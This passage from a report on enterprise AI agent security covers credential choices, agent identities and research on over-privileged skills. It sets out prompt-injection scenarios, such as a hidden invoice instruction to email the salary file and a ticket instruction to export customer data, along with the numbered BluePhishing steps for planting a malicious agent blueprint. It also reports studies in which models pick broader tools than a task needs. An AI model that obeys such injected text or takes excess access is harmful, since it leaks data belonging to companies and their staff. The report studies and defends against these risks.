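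By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. Binance has promised to cover customers' losses. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

The AI tool's role is still unclear. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, mentions an engineer's compromised laptop but no AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If the tool had more access than the engineer whose computer the attackers controlled, limiting it to his permissions might have stopped them from reaching his colleagues' systems. If he already had that access, the tool may only have saved the attackers time. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked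 to the affected engineers, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

### What the size of the losses depended on

| | Known audience | Time available to the attacker | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | more than 700 organizations potentially affected | at least 10 days of theft, after months of preparation | Salesforce records and some email |
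| Amazon Q | not given | 6 days | none |
| postmark-mcp | 1,643 downloads | up to 2 weeks on npm, longer on users' machines | unknown amount of email |
| Lilli | more than 43,000 employees | unknown | no evidence of client data loss |
| Binance's tool | not given | 9 days between use of the tool and the theft | about $6.3 billion before recoveries |

The number of users alone did not determine the losses. Lilli had the largest known audience but no confirmed theft, while the attackers at Binance needed only a few employees' computers. But these products differ in so many ways that we can learn little about any one cause by comparing them.

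Drift allows a better comparison, because one attacker used the same method against many companies in the same few weeks. Cloudflare lost the text of its support cases, including working keys, whereas Elastic found one exposed email account. The harm to each company depended largely on what the attacker could reach through the access it had granted and what it had stored there. The size of Drift's customer base determined how many companies could become victims, and a single break-in at Salesloft put hundreds at risk.

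Faster detection would have helped, but mostly before the theft itself. The export from Cloudflare took about three minutes, too little time for a person to understand an alert and act on it. But the attacker had already been in Cloudflare's Salesforce account for four and a half days, and the attackers at Binance waited nine days after taking over the developers' systems. The formula in the previous section, in which harm grows steadily with each day before withdrawal, better describes postmark-mcp, which copied each day's email for as long as it stayed installed.

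In at least four of the cases, the attacker got in without prompt injection. Attackers stole Drift's tokens, changed the code of Amazon Q and postmark-mcp, and reached Lilli's database through a web flaw. Testing these agents only for prompt injection would have missed all four problems. These cases don't show that prompt injection is rare, because a successful injection may look like normal use of the agent, so companies may be less likely to notice and report it.

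### What these cases cannot show about frequency

People hear about incidents when the loss is large, the company is famous or a researcher has a reason to publish. CodeWall says its agent suggested McKinsey as a target partly because the firm had a public policy on reporting security flaws, so the same flaw at a company without such a policy might have gone unnoticed. Koi had a reason to publicize postmark-mcp because it sells protection against such packages. Even a heavily investigated breach can remain mostly hidden from the public. By September 2025, 22 companies had confirmed that the Drift breach affected them, about 3% of the 700 that Google thought might be affected, although some of the rest may have lost nothing.

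There is also no reliable count of published agents that were used without harm, so a list of incidents cannot be turned into a rate. Larger surveys solve only part of this problem. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. The number it blocked as malicious rose in the first half of 2026 from about 600 to more than 3,000, roughly 0.3% of the total. That figure covers skills that strangers offer to the public, including some made for criminals, and does not show how many people installed them or what they lost. It also does not cover agents that employees build for one another. If a badly configured help desk agent shows a clerk the salary table, the company may never find out, and if it does, it has little reason to tell anyone.

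## Whose account a published agent uses

Whether a clerk can get a salary table from an agent depends mostly on which account the agent uses to open the table. Even if the agent requires every user to log in, it can still open the company's files with someone else's account.

### A junior employee asks for the salary file

Suppose a finance director builds an agent that answers questions about budgets. The director connects it to the finance department's shared folders, one of which contains everyone's salaries, and publishes the agent to the whole company. A junior employee then asks the agent for the salary file.

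If the agent uses end-user credentials, it has to fetch the file through the employee's own account. According to Microsoft, a Copilot Studio agent that needs the file system shows the employee a login card or link, unless it can use a session she already has open. Once she has logged in, the agent uses a temporary token in her name to request the file. The file system checks her permissions and denies the request, regardless of the agent's instructions.

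A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. When an agent uses one, an employee who asks it for a file sees no login prompt, because the agent uses the same account for everyone. She can get the file only if an administrator has given that account access to the folder it is in.

If the agent uses the builder's personal account, the finance director logs in once while building it, and the agent reuses that connection for every user. The file system receives what looks like a request from the director and sends the file, which the agent passes on to the junior employee.

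| Account the agent uses | Junior employee asks | Director asks | Name in the file system's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end user's | refused | gets the file | whoever asked |
| A service account that can open every finance folder | gets the file | gets the file | the service account |
| A service account that can open only the budget folder | refused | refused | the service account |
| The director's | gets the file | gets the file | the director |

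Security engineers call it privilege escalation when someone gains access that nobody meant to give them. A service account allows this only if someone has given the account too many permissions. Using the director's account makes it almost certain, because a director can open far more than most of the agent's users can. The file system's log will also show the director's name instead of the employee's, so an investigator can't tell from it who used the agent.

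The choice of account doesn't protect a file that the director has uploaded to the agent, because the agent can read it without logging in. Sharing can also undo the protection that end-user credentials provide. When an Agent Builder agent is shared with people by name, they can also get access to its SharePoint files, and according to Collab365's *Microsoft gives tenant admins control over who can receive Copilot agents*, this happens automatically. If the salary file is among them, the junior employee's own login will open it.

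### Shared logins in ChatGPT and Slack

The builder of a ChatGPT workspace agent chooses which account the agent uses for each connected app. OpenAI calls the options "end-user account" and "agent-owned account". The name "agent-owned" is slightly misleading because it covers both a service account and the builder's own account. OpenAI recommends a service account where possible, and tells builders not to use a personal one unless they understand the risks.

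Builders don't have this choice in Slack, where every app must use a shared connection because, as OpenAI explains, Slack cannot pause a run while each user logs in. Moving a safe agent to Slack can therefore make it unsafe. If the finance agent used end-user credentials in ChatGPT, it refused the junior employee. To put it in a Slack channel, the director has to replace its connection to the finance folders with a shared one. If the director uses their own account for this, the same employee can get the file by asking in the channel. OpenAI advises builders to use a trusted channel with only company employees and to limit what the connection can do.

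OpenAI warns that anyone who can use an agent with agent-owned connections may be able to read data or perform actions "as the creator". Administrators can decide who may take this risk, because publishing such an agent requires a separate permission. But the permission covers both personal and service accounts, so an administrator who grants it for service accounts also lets the builder publish with a personal login. By default, ChatGPT asks for approval before an agent changes anything in another system, but this doesn't cover reading data, such as a salary file.

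More people may later be able to use the director's account. If the director has shared the agent with a group, whoever manages the group's membership also decides who can act through the director's login. Colleagues with editing rights can rewrite the agent's instructions and publish new versions while some connected accounts remain the owner's, so an editor might change what the agent does in the director's name. OpenAI gives Enterprise customers a record of every run and every change to an agent, which an investigator could compare with the file system's log to find out who actually made a request.

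### Which account Copilot Studio uses by default

Copilot Studio also lets the builder choose between end-user credentials and "maker-provided" ones, meaning the builder's. Researchers disagree about which is the default. Microsoft's Defender researchers say that Copilot Studio's tools default to end-user credentials, and that a builder who switches to maker-provided ones gets a security warning. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio defaults to the builder's credentials, so an agent typically has its builder's access, which is often far greater than its users'.

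The default probably depends on the type of tool. In the same article, Microsoft's researchers write that builders sometimes leave an agent on their own account "because it is the default setting of certain tools", but they don't say which tools. Two builders' experiences fit Microsoft's general claim. On a Microsoft support forum in January 2026, one builder wanted an agent to look up records in ServiceNow, a help desk system, through his own read-only account, and had to change the tool to maker-provided credentials. On the blog It Ain't Boring, another builder describes getting the same login error repeatedly with end-user credentials. The tool worked after a switch to maker-provided credentials. Neither case rules out a different default for other tools.

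The credentials that builders are allowed to choose matter more to an administrator than the ones Copilot Studio selects by default. Maxwell-Stewart has the stronger argument on this point, since Microsoft's documentation confirms that builders can use either kind of credential unless an administrator intervenes. There is no public count of how many published agents run on their makers' accounts. A company that uses Microsoft Defender can count its own using the researchers' ready-made searches for published agents and MCP tools with maker credentials.

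The two builders' stories also show why people switch to maker-provided credentials. End-user credentials often fail in ways that builders don't see in their own tests, because builders have access to everything involved. Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, compares this to the programmer's excuse "works on my computer". He describes an agent that passes some of its work to other agents. Sharing the main agent does not share the others, so it works for its builder and fails for everyone else. If the agent runs a workflow that calls another agent through the user's connection, users also need access to the place where the workflow is stored, which sharing the agent does not give them. These failures are safe, since nobody sees data they shouldn't. But a builder whose colleagues are complaining can end most login failures by changing one setting to maker-provided credentials.

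### Microsoft's two ways of stopping it

Microsoft lets administrators forbid maker-provided credentials. The setting is off by default and applies to an environment, a container where a company groups agents and sets rules for them. Microsoft first planned the setting's general release for 30 October 2025, according to a notice republished by itelio, then moved it to 25 August 2026, according to a later notice from itelio.

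Turning it on immediately switches every tool of every agent in the environment to end-user credentials, including tools that run through automated workflows. Users have to log in the next time they start a conversation. The setting also blocks other stored credentials, such as API keys. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working, because nobody is there to log in. Microsoft recommends the restriction for sensitive environments where builders share agents with other people. A company that also needs scheduled agents could keep them in a separate environment with few builders.

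A newer check prevents people from sharing agents and workflows that rely on unsafe identities, "such as maker or system credentials not intended for reuse". Microsoft's notice, which itelio also carries, set the public preview for 24 July 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), builders can still build and revise an agent within their company's rules. The finance director could presumably test the agent with a personal account, but could not then share it with the company. Blocking the agent at sharing is better than relying on the earlier warnings, because a builder can ignore those.

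According to Microsoft's release plan, the check was due for general release in September 2026 and would reach builders automatically, though all dates in the plan may change. How much it prevents will depend on how it recognises an unsafe service account. It should be simple to detect that an agent uses the director's personal login. But a service account that can open every finance folder is safe for an agent that only the finance team uses, and unsafe once the whole company can use the agent. To catch that, the check would have to compare the account's access with the access of everyone who receives the agent.

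### Giving the agent its own identity

Microsoft also gives agents accounts of their own. Entra, its directory service, keeps the list of a company's users and devices and controls what each can access. Entra Agent ID adds agents to that list. Simform, a software consultancy, reports that Copilot Studio began creating agent identities in May 2026 and has given one to every new agent since July. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* confirms that companies cannot opt out. Copilot Studio creates the identity as soon as someone starts building an agent, before anyone has reviewed the agent. Agents built in Agent Builder don't get an identity.

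An identity in the directory makes an agent easier to control. Administrators can see its permissions and logins, and can disable it without locking a person out. When the agent uses that identity to open files, the logs record the agent's own name. But an agent with an identity does not necessarily use it for everything. Compass Security (2026) describes three ways for an agent with an Agent ID to log in: as itself, on behalf of a user, or through a user account of its own. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (July 2026) still warned that a user with few permissions may be able to run an agent that reaches another system under its maker's identity.

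Companies may also overestimate how far their login rules apply. Entra's Conditional Access can, for example, refuse a login from a device that doesn't meet the company's standards. Simform says Entra applies these rules to a Copilot Studio agent's identity only when the agent runs in Microsoft Teams. The same agent on a public website connects to other systems through an older route that the rules don't cover.

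Some agents now get a full user account as well. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, presents these accounts as a way for Copilot Studio agents to do recurring work. According to Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, such an agent can have a directory profile and a place in the organization chart, and can join Teams and Outlook with limited permissions. For security purposes, this is a service account. If the finance agent's account can open the salary folder, everyone who can use the agent may be able to get the salaries, as with any other shared login.

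Every agent identity must have a sponsor, a person accountable for the agent's purpose and how long the company keeps it. An owner, who handles the technical side, is optional. The sponsor of a new Copilot Studio agent is normally its builder, and Simform found no setting for choosing a different default sponsor. The company therefore has someone to ask about the agent, but that person is normally too closely involved to provide an independent check.

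When a sponsor leaves, sponsorship passes to the sponsor's manager only if an administrator has already set up the transfer in the company's procedure for leavers and the directory names the manager. Otherwise the finance agent can keep running after the director resigns, with a former employee as its sponsor. Simform found these conditions in Microsoft's detailed instructions, although Microsoft's overview describes the transfer as automatic.

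### When many identities share one template

Agent identities are created from templates called blueprints. One blueprint can produce many identities, each with its own permissions, but Compass Security points out that the blueprint holds the credentials they all log in with. Someone who steals those credentials can therefore compromise every agent created from the blueprint. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) adds that the risk extends across organizations. If a software company sells an agent to many customers from one blueprint, an attacker who can add a credential to that blueprint can reach the agent's identity at every customer. The attacker would need only one break-in, as at Salesloft, and narrow permissions at each customer would again limit the loss.

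A blueprint can also be malicious from the start. In November 2026 Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) described a way to trick a company into approving one. The security company notes that Agent ID closely follows Microsoft's older system for applications and inherits many of its weaknesses. Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, a Russian news report, explains the steps:

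1. The attacker creates a blueprint in their own Microsoft cloud account and sends someone at the target company a link to approve it. The link opens Microsoft's genuine approval screen, so checking the web address doesn't help.
2. If an ordinary employee approves, the attacker can get at most that employee's access. An administrator can approve access for the whole company.
3. Microsoft's system then automatically allows the blueprint to create agent identities inside the company, up to 250 of them. The company can control the original approval but cannot revoke this particular right.
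4. The attacker looks up the company's identifier and that of an employee to name as sponsor, which the researchers say is possible without breaking in. With these and the blueprint's own secret, the attacker creates an agent and gets a token for it.

The new agents can inherit permissions that the attacker requested through the blueprint. In Proofpoint's experiment, those permissions gave access to information about the company's users and groups. The inherited user permissions did not appear in Entra during the tests, so an administrator who inspected the new agent there would have seen less access than it had. The attack also shows a limit of sponsorship, because the directory would list a real employee as the sponsor of an agent they have never heard of.

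Press coverage differed on whether this is already happening. Fadilpašić's (2026) headline, *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, presents it as something criminals do. eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers, and Antipov states that there is no evidence of real attacks. So far, then, BluePhishing has been shown to work only in an experiment. It still deserves attention because criminals already use the same trick with ordinary applications. Proofpoint has seen email campaigns that impersonated more than 50 applications to win approval for access.

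*Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* (Redmond, 2026) reports that ordinary users will be able to create blueprints by default, though administrators can turn this off. Antipov says the change, planned for November, gives attackers more opportunities. It probably matters little for BluePhishing, where the blueprint sits in the attacker's own cloud account, and more for an attacker who has already taken over an employee's account. Proofpoint advises companies to restrict who can approve outside blueprints, check the access those blueprints request, and watch the logs for newly created agents.

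### Choosing an account

End-user credentials solve the problem of the junior employee, but they give an attacker other opportunities. Suppose the finance director uses a colleague's agent to summarise invoices, and the agent works through the director's account. A supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions to find the salary file and send it to an outside address. The file system allows the request because the director has permission to open the file. If the agent's connectors let it open that folder and send the message, the salary data leaves the company even though no user has gained access they lacked.

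A little set notation makes the trade-off clearer. Let Aᵤ be everything that user u may open, and let S be everything that a shared account may open. Through an agent with the shared account, user u can reach whatever is in S but not in Aᵤ. Nobody gains anything only if

S ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

so the shared account must open nothing that even one of the agent's n users may not see. Each new user can only shrink the right-hand side. An account that suits ten people in finance may be able to open every budget, while an account for the whole company should open little more than the staff handbook. An agent can thus become unsafe when its audience grows, even if nobody changes its permissions.

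When an agent runs with end-user credentials, an attacker who hijacks a run can reach whatever the agent can access through that user's account. If the attacker can hijack runs for every user, the total is everything the agent can access through all of their accounts, which grows with the audience. Narrower connectors reduce both this total and the reach of any single run, so least privilege is still necessary whichever account the agent uses.

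A shared service account can be safer than end-user credentials when all users may see everything the agent needs. If an agent answers questions about the staff handbook through an account that can read only the handbook, an attacker who hijacks the agent gets only the handbook. With end-user credentials and a broad connector, the same attacker might get the director's files. For data that only some users may see, such as salaries or customer records, end-user credentials are the better choice, even though they require extra logins.

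The builder's personal account is hard to justify in either situation, because it has all the access the builder's job requires and gains more when the builder is promoted. Microsoft's documentation accepts it for low-risk tasks, such as fetching a weather forecast or finding the support team's phone number for a postcode, but a service account would do these just as well.

Sometimes the product or the task rules out end-user credentials. Copilot Studio supports them for tools in Teams, SharePoint and custom websites, but not in mobile apps or on its demo website. A report that runs every Monday at six has no user to log in. Dynamics Communities' *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* described a planned feature that would let an event start an agent with the end user's credentials, but the feature does not appear in Microsoft's release plan for April to September 2026. Without such a feature,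 it is safest to give the Monday report its own account that can open only the report's sources, and to send the report to a fixed list of people who may see all of them. Letting the whole company ask the same agent questions would bring back the problem of the salary file.

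## How much access published agents hold, and how to narrow it

End-user credentials keep a junior employee from getting the salary file through the finance director's agent. But the agent may still be able to open every folder its current user can, although it needs only one to answer budget questions.

Most measurements of extra access come from skills in public marketplaces, because anyone can download and inspect them. Outsiders can't easily study the agents that employees build for one another inside companies.

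### When an action goes beyond the task

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, because an agent's job changes with every request. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore judge each sensitive action against the request that led to it. They count an action as over-privileged if either the user's request does not authorise it or the agent could complete the task without it.

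One example is a skill that records how long its user spends on focused work and charts the results. When the user asks for last week's chart, the skill's instructions also have the agent send the report to someone on Telegram, a messaging service, and collect network settings and the history of typed commands. The agent doesn't need to do any of this to produce the chart. But sending the report would be fine if the user had asked to share it, so judging whether that action is over-privileged requires knowing the user's request as well as the skill.

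SkillScope, the tool that Wu and colleagues built, tests this by replaying tasks:

1. It maps the skill's instructions and scripts as a graph of connected actions. A language model picks out the actions that may not fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. For each suspect action, a model writes requests that should lead the agent to it, with dummy files where the task needs them.
3. SkillScope runs each request in an isolated environment, then runs it again with the suspect action removed or disabled.
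4. A model judges whether the request authorised the action, and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.

Wu and colleagues tested the tool on 200 skills that people had labelled by hand, half of them over-privileged. It found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of real cases found, was 94.53%. They then ran it on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed 6,590 as over-privileged, almost one in ten. The excess was in the written instructions of 5,541 skills and in the scripts of 1,498 (some had both), so a reviewer who scans only the code would miss most of the over-privileged skills.

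When the researchers checked 300 flagged marketplace skills by hand, they confirmed about 94%. The first test suggested a much lower share. If SkillScope wrongly flagged 6% of all acceptable skills in the marketplaces, as it did in that test, nearly 4,000 of the 6,590 flags would be false alarms. The acceptable skills in the labelled set were probably harder to judge than most, which would explain the difference. The count still depends heavily on language models, which write the test requests and judge the outcomes. The tool also has trouble with skills that need a login to an outside service, so it may miss some cases.

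### What a skill could do

SkillScope counts what skills do beyond a request, whereas *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured what they could do regardless of the request. A skill directs an agent that already has access to files, accounts and the internet, and adds no access of its own. The researchers searched each skill's files for evidence of how much of the agent's access it could use.

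Of 6,309 skills examined from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, half could use a shell, the command line through which a program can do almost anything its user can. About a third could read files, slightly fewer could write files or send data over the internet, and 13% could access passwords or keys. Seven in ten had at least one of these or similar powers. The scanner flagged only about one in twenty as malicious or suspicious.

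A reviewer who looks only for bad intent would therefore pass many skills that could do serious damage if an attacker hijacked the agent using them. Of the 1,621 listings that Pandey and colleagues placed in their two highest exposure levels, 1,306 had no threat verdict. Popular skills were, if anything, somewhat more likely to have dangerous access. On ClawHub, 70% of the most downloaded group carried a risk of this kind, compared with 62% of the least downloaded group, and the pattern on skillsmp was similar.

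A reviewer with little time could start with listings that combine risky powers. Pandey and colleagues found 628 that combined access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send data out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", because a prompt injection can make the agent send the private data to an attacker. Pandey and colleagues think a marketplace could read this many listings by hand.

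These figures do not describe the marketplaces as a whole, because Pandey and colleagues left out the most popular listings, which already get scrutiny, and the ones that nobody uses. A single publisher accounts for 266 of the listings. A model inferred the powers from the files, and only about one skill in twelve was seen using a shell during its test run, though one run exercises little of what a skill can do. When the researchers scanned 89 listings again, 84% got the same verdict. Three of the five authors work at Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outsider has evaluated the scanner. In one check that supports the figures, the researchers read in full 140 listings without a threat verdict and found no missed threat.

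### Why skills declare less than they can do

A skill's author can list tools in a header at the top of the instruction file. Of the 6,061 listings whose header Pandey and colleagues could read, only 770 listed any. Only 166 of those lists matched what the skill could do, while 59% understated it and 39% overstated it. Some did both, by leaving out one kind of tool and listing another that the skill didn't need.

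Earlier studies of phone apps, browser extensions and voice assistants found that developers usually requested more permissions than they needed. This happens because of how permissions are enforced. A phone blocks an app from using anything it has not requested, so developers soon notice a missing permission when the app doesn't work, but nothing alerts them to an unnecessary one.

The tool list in a skill does not restrict which tools the skill can use. In at least one major agent, listed tools run without asking the user first, and all other tools remain available. A skill can still use the shell if its developer forgets to list it, so developers have little reason to complete the list. The format also has no term for access to passwords and keys, which a reviewer would especially want to know about. Willison (2025) quotes the specification's warning that the list field is experimental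 and that support for it may vary, so the same skill might ask for confirmation in one agent and not in another.

Tool lists more often omit tools the agent uses than include tools it doesn't need, but including unneeded tools can do more direct harm. Leaving out the shell misleads a reviewer, though the agent will still ask before using it. The agent can use a listed tool without asking, and 304 listings included a tool the agent didn't need.

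Requiring authors to fill in the list would not solve the problem. Authors on ClawHub declared tools almost twice as often as those on skillsmp, but 88% of their lists understated the skill's access, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

### Whether models choose the narrower tool

Extra access would matter less if models didn't use it. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by offering ten models a choice between narrow and broad ways of doing the same task. For example, to tell a user how many unread emails they have, a model could choose a skill that can only list folders and counts, or one that can also read, send and delete messages in bulk.

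In the first part of the test, the models failed on 36% to 53% of requests, nearly always because they picked a broader skill than necessary. When the request made the required access clear, they failed on 3% to 17%. In the second part, Li and colleagues gave each model the right skill, with its limits written out, and asked it to choose tools. Failure rates ranged from 45% to 67%, and rose to at least 75% for every model when a broader tool was more convenient, for instance because it didn't require a folder name. Li and colleagues conclude that stating a limit does not enforce it.

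The test probably exaggerates the problem. Nobody told the models to prefer the least powerful option. In the second part, any tool outside the reference answer counted as over-privileged, even if it was no more powerful than the right one. On shopping tasks, no model matched the reference answer more than 2.2% of the time, which suggests the reference answers were hard to infer from the descriptions. Most of the models also have successors.

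Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, used a stricter definition of failure and found lower failure rates for some of the same models. Each of their 544 tasks came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. They counted a failure only when a model used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. Six of eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did it in less than 10%, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 had failed 57% of the time in the second part of FORTIS.

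Temporary errors made the models much more likely to choose powerful tools. Yang and colleagues made the ordinary tools fail at first with errors such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent that behaves well in its builder's tests may therefore choose an administrator's tool when the customer database is slow.

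Telling the model which tools are powerful helps. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on eight models with a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". Labels alone mostly made the models try more ordinary tools before turning to a powerful one. Labels combined with an instruction to use the least powerful tool worked better. Qwen3.5-397B improved most, completing 51% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 19%, but it still used one in 39% of tasks. If an agent must never use a certain tool, its builder has to remove it.

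### Ways to narrow access, and their limits

The simplest restriction is a read-only connector. In ChatGPT, administrators can allow an app's read actions and block its write actions, where the app supports this. A hijacked agent then can't delete records or send messages through that app, but it may still read far too much, and the data can leave through another tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant with a broad access token for GitHub. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project its user can open. To summarise one project's open issues, it needs only two read tools for that project. Blocking the 16 write tools would still let it read every other project the user can open.

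Even data that an agent needs can go somewhere its user doesn't expect. *SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) examined 563 skills that handle personal data and flagged 307 for privacy harms that could occur while the skill does its advertised job. One skill lets users ask questions about their Apple Health data, but its instructions send health-related questions to an outside service that its description doesn't name. Removing the skill's access to health data would make it useless, so the remedy is to control where the data goes. The figure of 307 is rough because human annotators agreed with the paper's tool on 83% of the data operations they judged, only modestly more often than chance would produce.

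Connector policies let an administrator set limits for a whole company. According to OpenAI, administrators decide which apps and actions are available in ChatGPT, and can restrict the values that agents may pass to an app. But a company-wide limit has to be loose enough for the agent that needs the most access. If one sales agent must email customers, the administrator can't forbid outside recipients for everyone. Apps also change, and OpenAI advises administrators to check whether new actions turn on automatically or wait for review. If they turn on automatically, an approved agent could gain abilities that its reviewers never saw.

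Builders can set tighter limits for a single agent, which OpenAI calls action constraints. The builder describes a restriction in ordinary language, ChatGPT turns it into a rule, and the builder checks the rule before adding it. A rule might allow email only to addresses at the company's own domain, or let the agent read only one Google document. The email rule would block the attack Microsoft's researchers describe, in which injected text makes an agent email internal data to an outsider.

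Action constraints limit the requests an agent can make to an app, but they don't filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder forbids an agent to search email for "confidential", but the agent can still receive a confidential email in the results of another search. To keep data from the agent altogether, someone has to restrict access to the data in the system that stores it. Constraints also work only with supported apps, and builders don't have to add them.

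Human approval adds a check just before an action. In ChatGPT, a builder may be able to turn off the default approval requests for write actions, or keep them only for certain actions. But people get used to approving requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that the users were careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable, but seeing mostly reasonable requests is also how people form the habit of approving. In the earlier example, each user starts two runs a day and one run in 100,000 does harm. If every run requires one approval, a user will see a harmful request about once in 137 years. Approval is more useful for rare, serious actions, such as a refund above a certain amount, where the user has a reason to stop and read.

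A permission list would provide real protection if the software running the agent blocked everything not on it. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10*, a catalogue of security risks, recommends such lists to counter over-privileged skills. A draft rated this risk "High", behind only malicious skills and compromised suppliers, which it rated "Critical". OWASP published version 1.0 in August 2026, according to *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*, a post by the security company Mend. OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* proposes a standard header that must list permissions and that forbids network access unless the company has an explicit exception policy.

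A header in this format still has no effect until an agent's software enforces it. Even then, a skill with permission to use a shell can do almost anything through it, so the rest of its permission list offers little protection. The list also has to come from someone other than the skill's author. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor work out each skill's powers from its files and tie the result to the version they inspected.

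Access can also expire. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with very little access and borrow more for a short time, within limits that its owner has set. Each loan would use up part of a budget, and more powerful access would cost more. They suggest relative weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The price would also rise as the agent approached a forbidden combination, such as the lethal trifecta. If φ is the share of that combination the agent has already held during a session, the system multiplies the price by

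1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three powers and 3 for an agent with two. The system refuses to grant a third. A power counts until the session ends, even if the access expires sooner, because the agent may retain what it read.

Parkinson and colleagues have not tested this proposal, but simpler forms of temporary access already exist. They offer less protection against attackers who work quickly. Tokens that expired after an hour might have shortened the attacker's days-long access to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, unless the attacker could keep stealing new ones. They would not have interrupted the export, which took three minutes.

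### The help desk agent with less access

Microsoft's hypothetical help desk agent illustrates how these controls work together. Its builder connected it to a company database through an MCP tool and published it without requiring users to log in. Suppose the builder also let it send email to any recipient the model chose.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users | anyone with the link | support staff who log in |
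| Customer data | every table that the agent's fixed account can open | name, product and open cases of customers with a ticket assigned to the employee |
| Changes | whatever the fixed account allows | notes on those tickets |
| Email | any recipient | only the customer named on the ticket, after the employee approves |
| Other tools | everything the MCP server offers | none |
| Duration | no end date | until the ticket closes |

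The most important change is to limit what the agent can read from the database. An administrator can create a view, a stored query that shows only selected rows and columns, and give the agent access to nothing else. The MCP server then offers a single lookup tool that takes a ticket number and checks that the ticket belongs to the employee asking. Because the database does the filtering, customer data outside the view never reaches the agent, which action constraints alone do not ensure.

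Suppose an attacker poses as a customer and submits a ticket with hidden instructions to email the whole customer list to an outside address. Before the changes, the agent could do this without anyone noticing. Afterwards, it can reach only the records of customers whose tickets the employee is handling. If the company has 200,000 customers and the employee has 30 open tickets, the number of records at risk falls from 200,000 to 30. The agent can email only the customer on the ticket, who here is the attacker, so the employee's approval is the last check against leaking the other 29 records. Limiting each run to one ticket lookup would remove that risk too, with little disruption to the support team.

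The attacker could still make the agent write a misleading note on the ticket or give the employee bad advice, and a dishonest employee could still copy customers' details one ticket at a time. The safer version also takes more work, and the builder needs a database administrator to create the view. That may be why a builder in a hurry would connect the whole database instead.

### Whether narrow permissions break useful work

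Restrictions can prevent agents from doing useful work. Wu and colleagues first tried deleting every action that SkillScope had confirmed as over-privileged. The agents could then complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks, because an action that is excessive for one request may be essential for another.

They got much better results by keeping each action and adding a condition for when to take it. The skill that draws charts, for example, would send its report to Telegram only if the user asked to share it. With these conditions, the agents completed all 249 tasks, and cases in which an action exceeded a request fell by 88.56%, from 472 to 54. In four commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, the conditions cut over-privileged actions by 86% to 90%.

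This is good evidence that agents can remain useful with narrower access, although it may overstate how well they do. The 249 tasks appear to be ones that SkillScope generated while looking for excessive actions, so other kinds of requests might fail more often. The conditions also work only if the model follows them. In some of the 54 remaining cases, the agent overlooked a condition buried in a long set of instructions, and a prompt injection might mislead an agent into thinking the user had asked for the action. Written conditions suit skills that aren't malicious but do too much by default. For actions that must never happen, such as exporting every customer record, the company needs a limit that the model can't override.

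Caution can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When Parkinson and colleagues combined labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool, the share of tasks completed fell by about five percentage points on two of the larger models. Even without labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only a fifth of the tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, although a second attempt would have worked. The least-privilege instruction, which also advises retrying, raised that to about a third. For a help desk, an agent that sometimes gives up is a much smaller problem than one that turns to an administrator's tool whenever a lookup fails.

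If a company instead left access broad and asked users to approve anything risky, approval would probably become a formality, judging by the approval figures. The same would happen with narrow access if ordinary work often hit the limits and every exception needed approval. The limits therefore have to fit the tasks that most users do most days.

An unusual task can have its own agent. If a support manager needs a weekly report on all customers, a separate reporting agent can have the access this requires and be available only to the manager. The builder shouldn't widen the help desk agent's access for everyone who uses it.

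## Review before an agent enters a company's catalogue

Most of the limits that would make the help desk agent safer are optional, and a builder in a hurry will skip them. A company can make them a condition of publishing by setting up a review gate, which an agent must pass before it reaches a wider audience. Microsoft 365 has one for its catalogue, while ChatGPT relies on publishing roles unless the company adds its own review.

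### One submission through Microsoft 365

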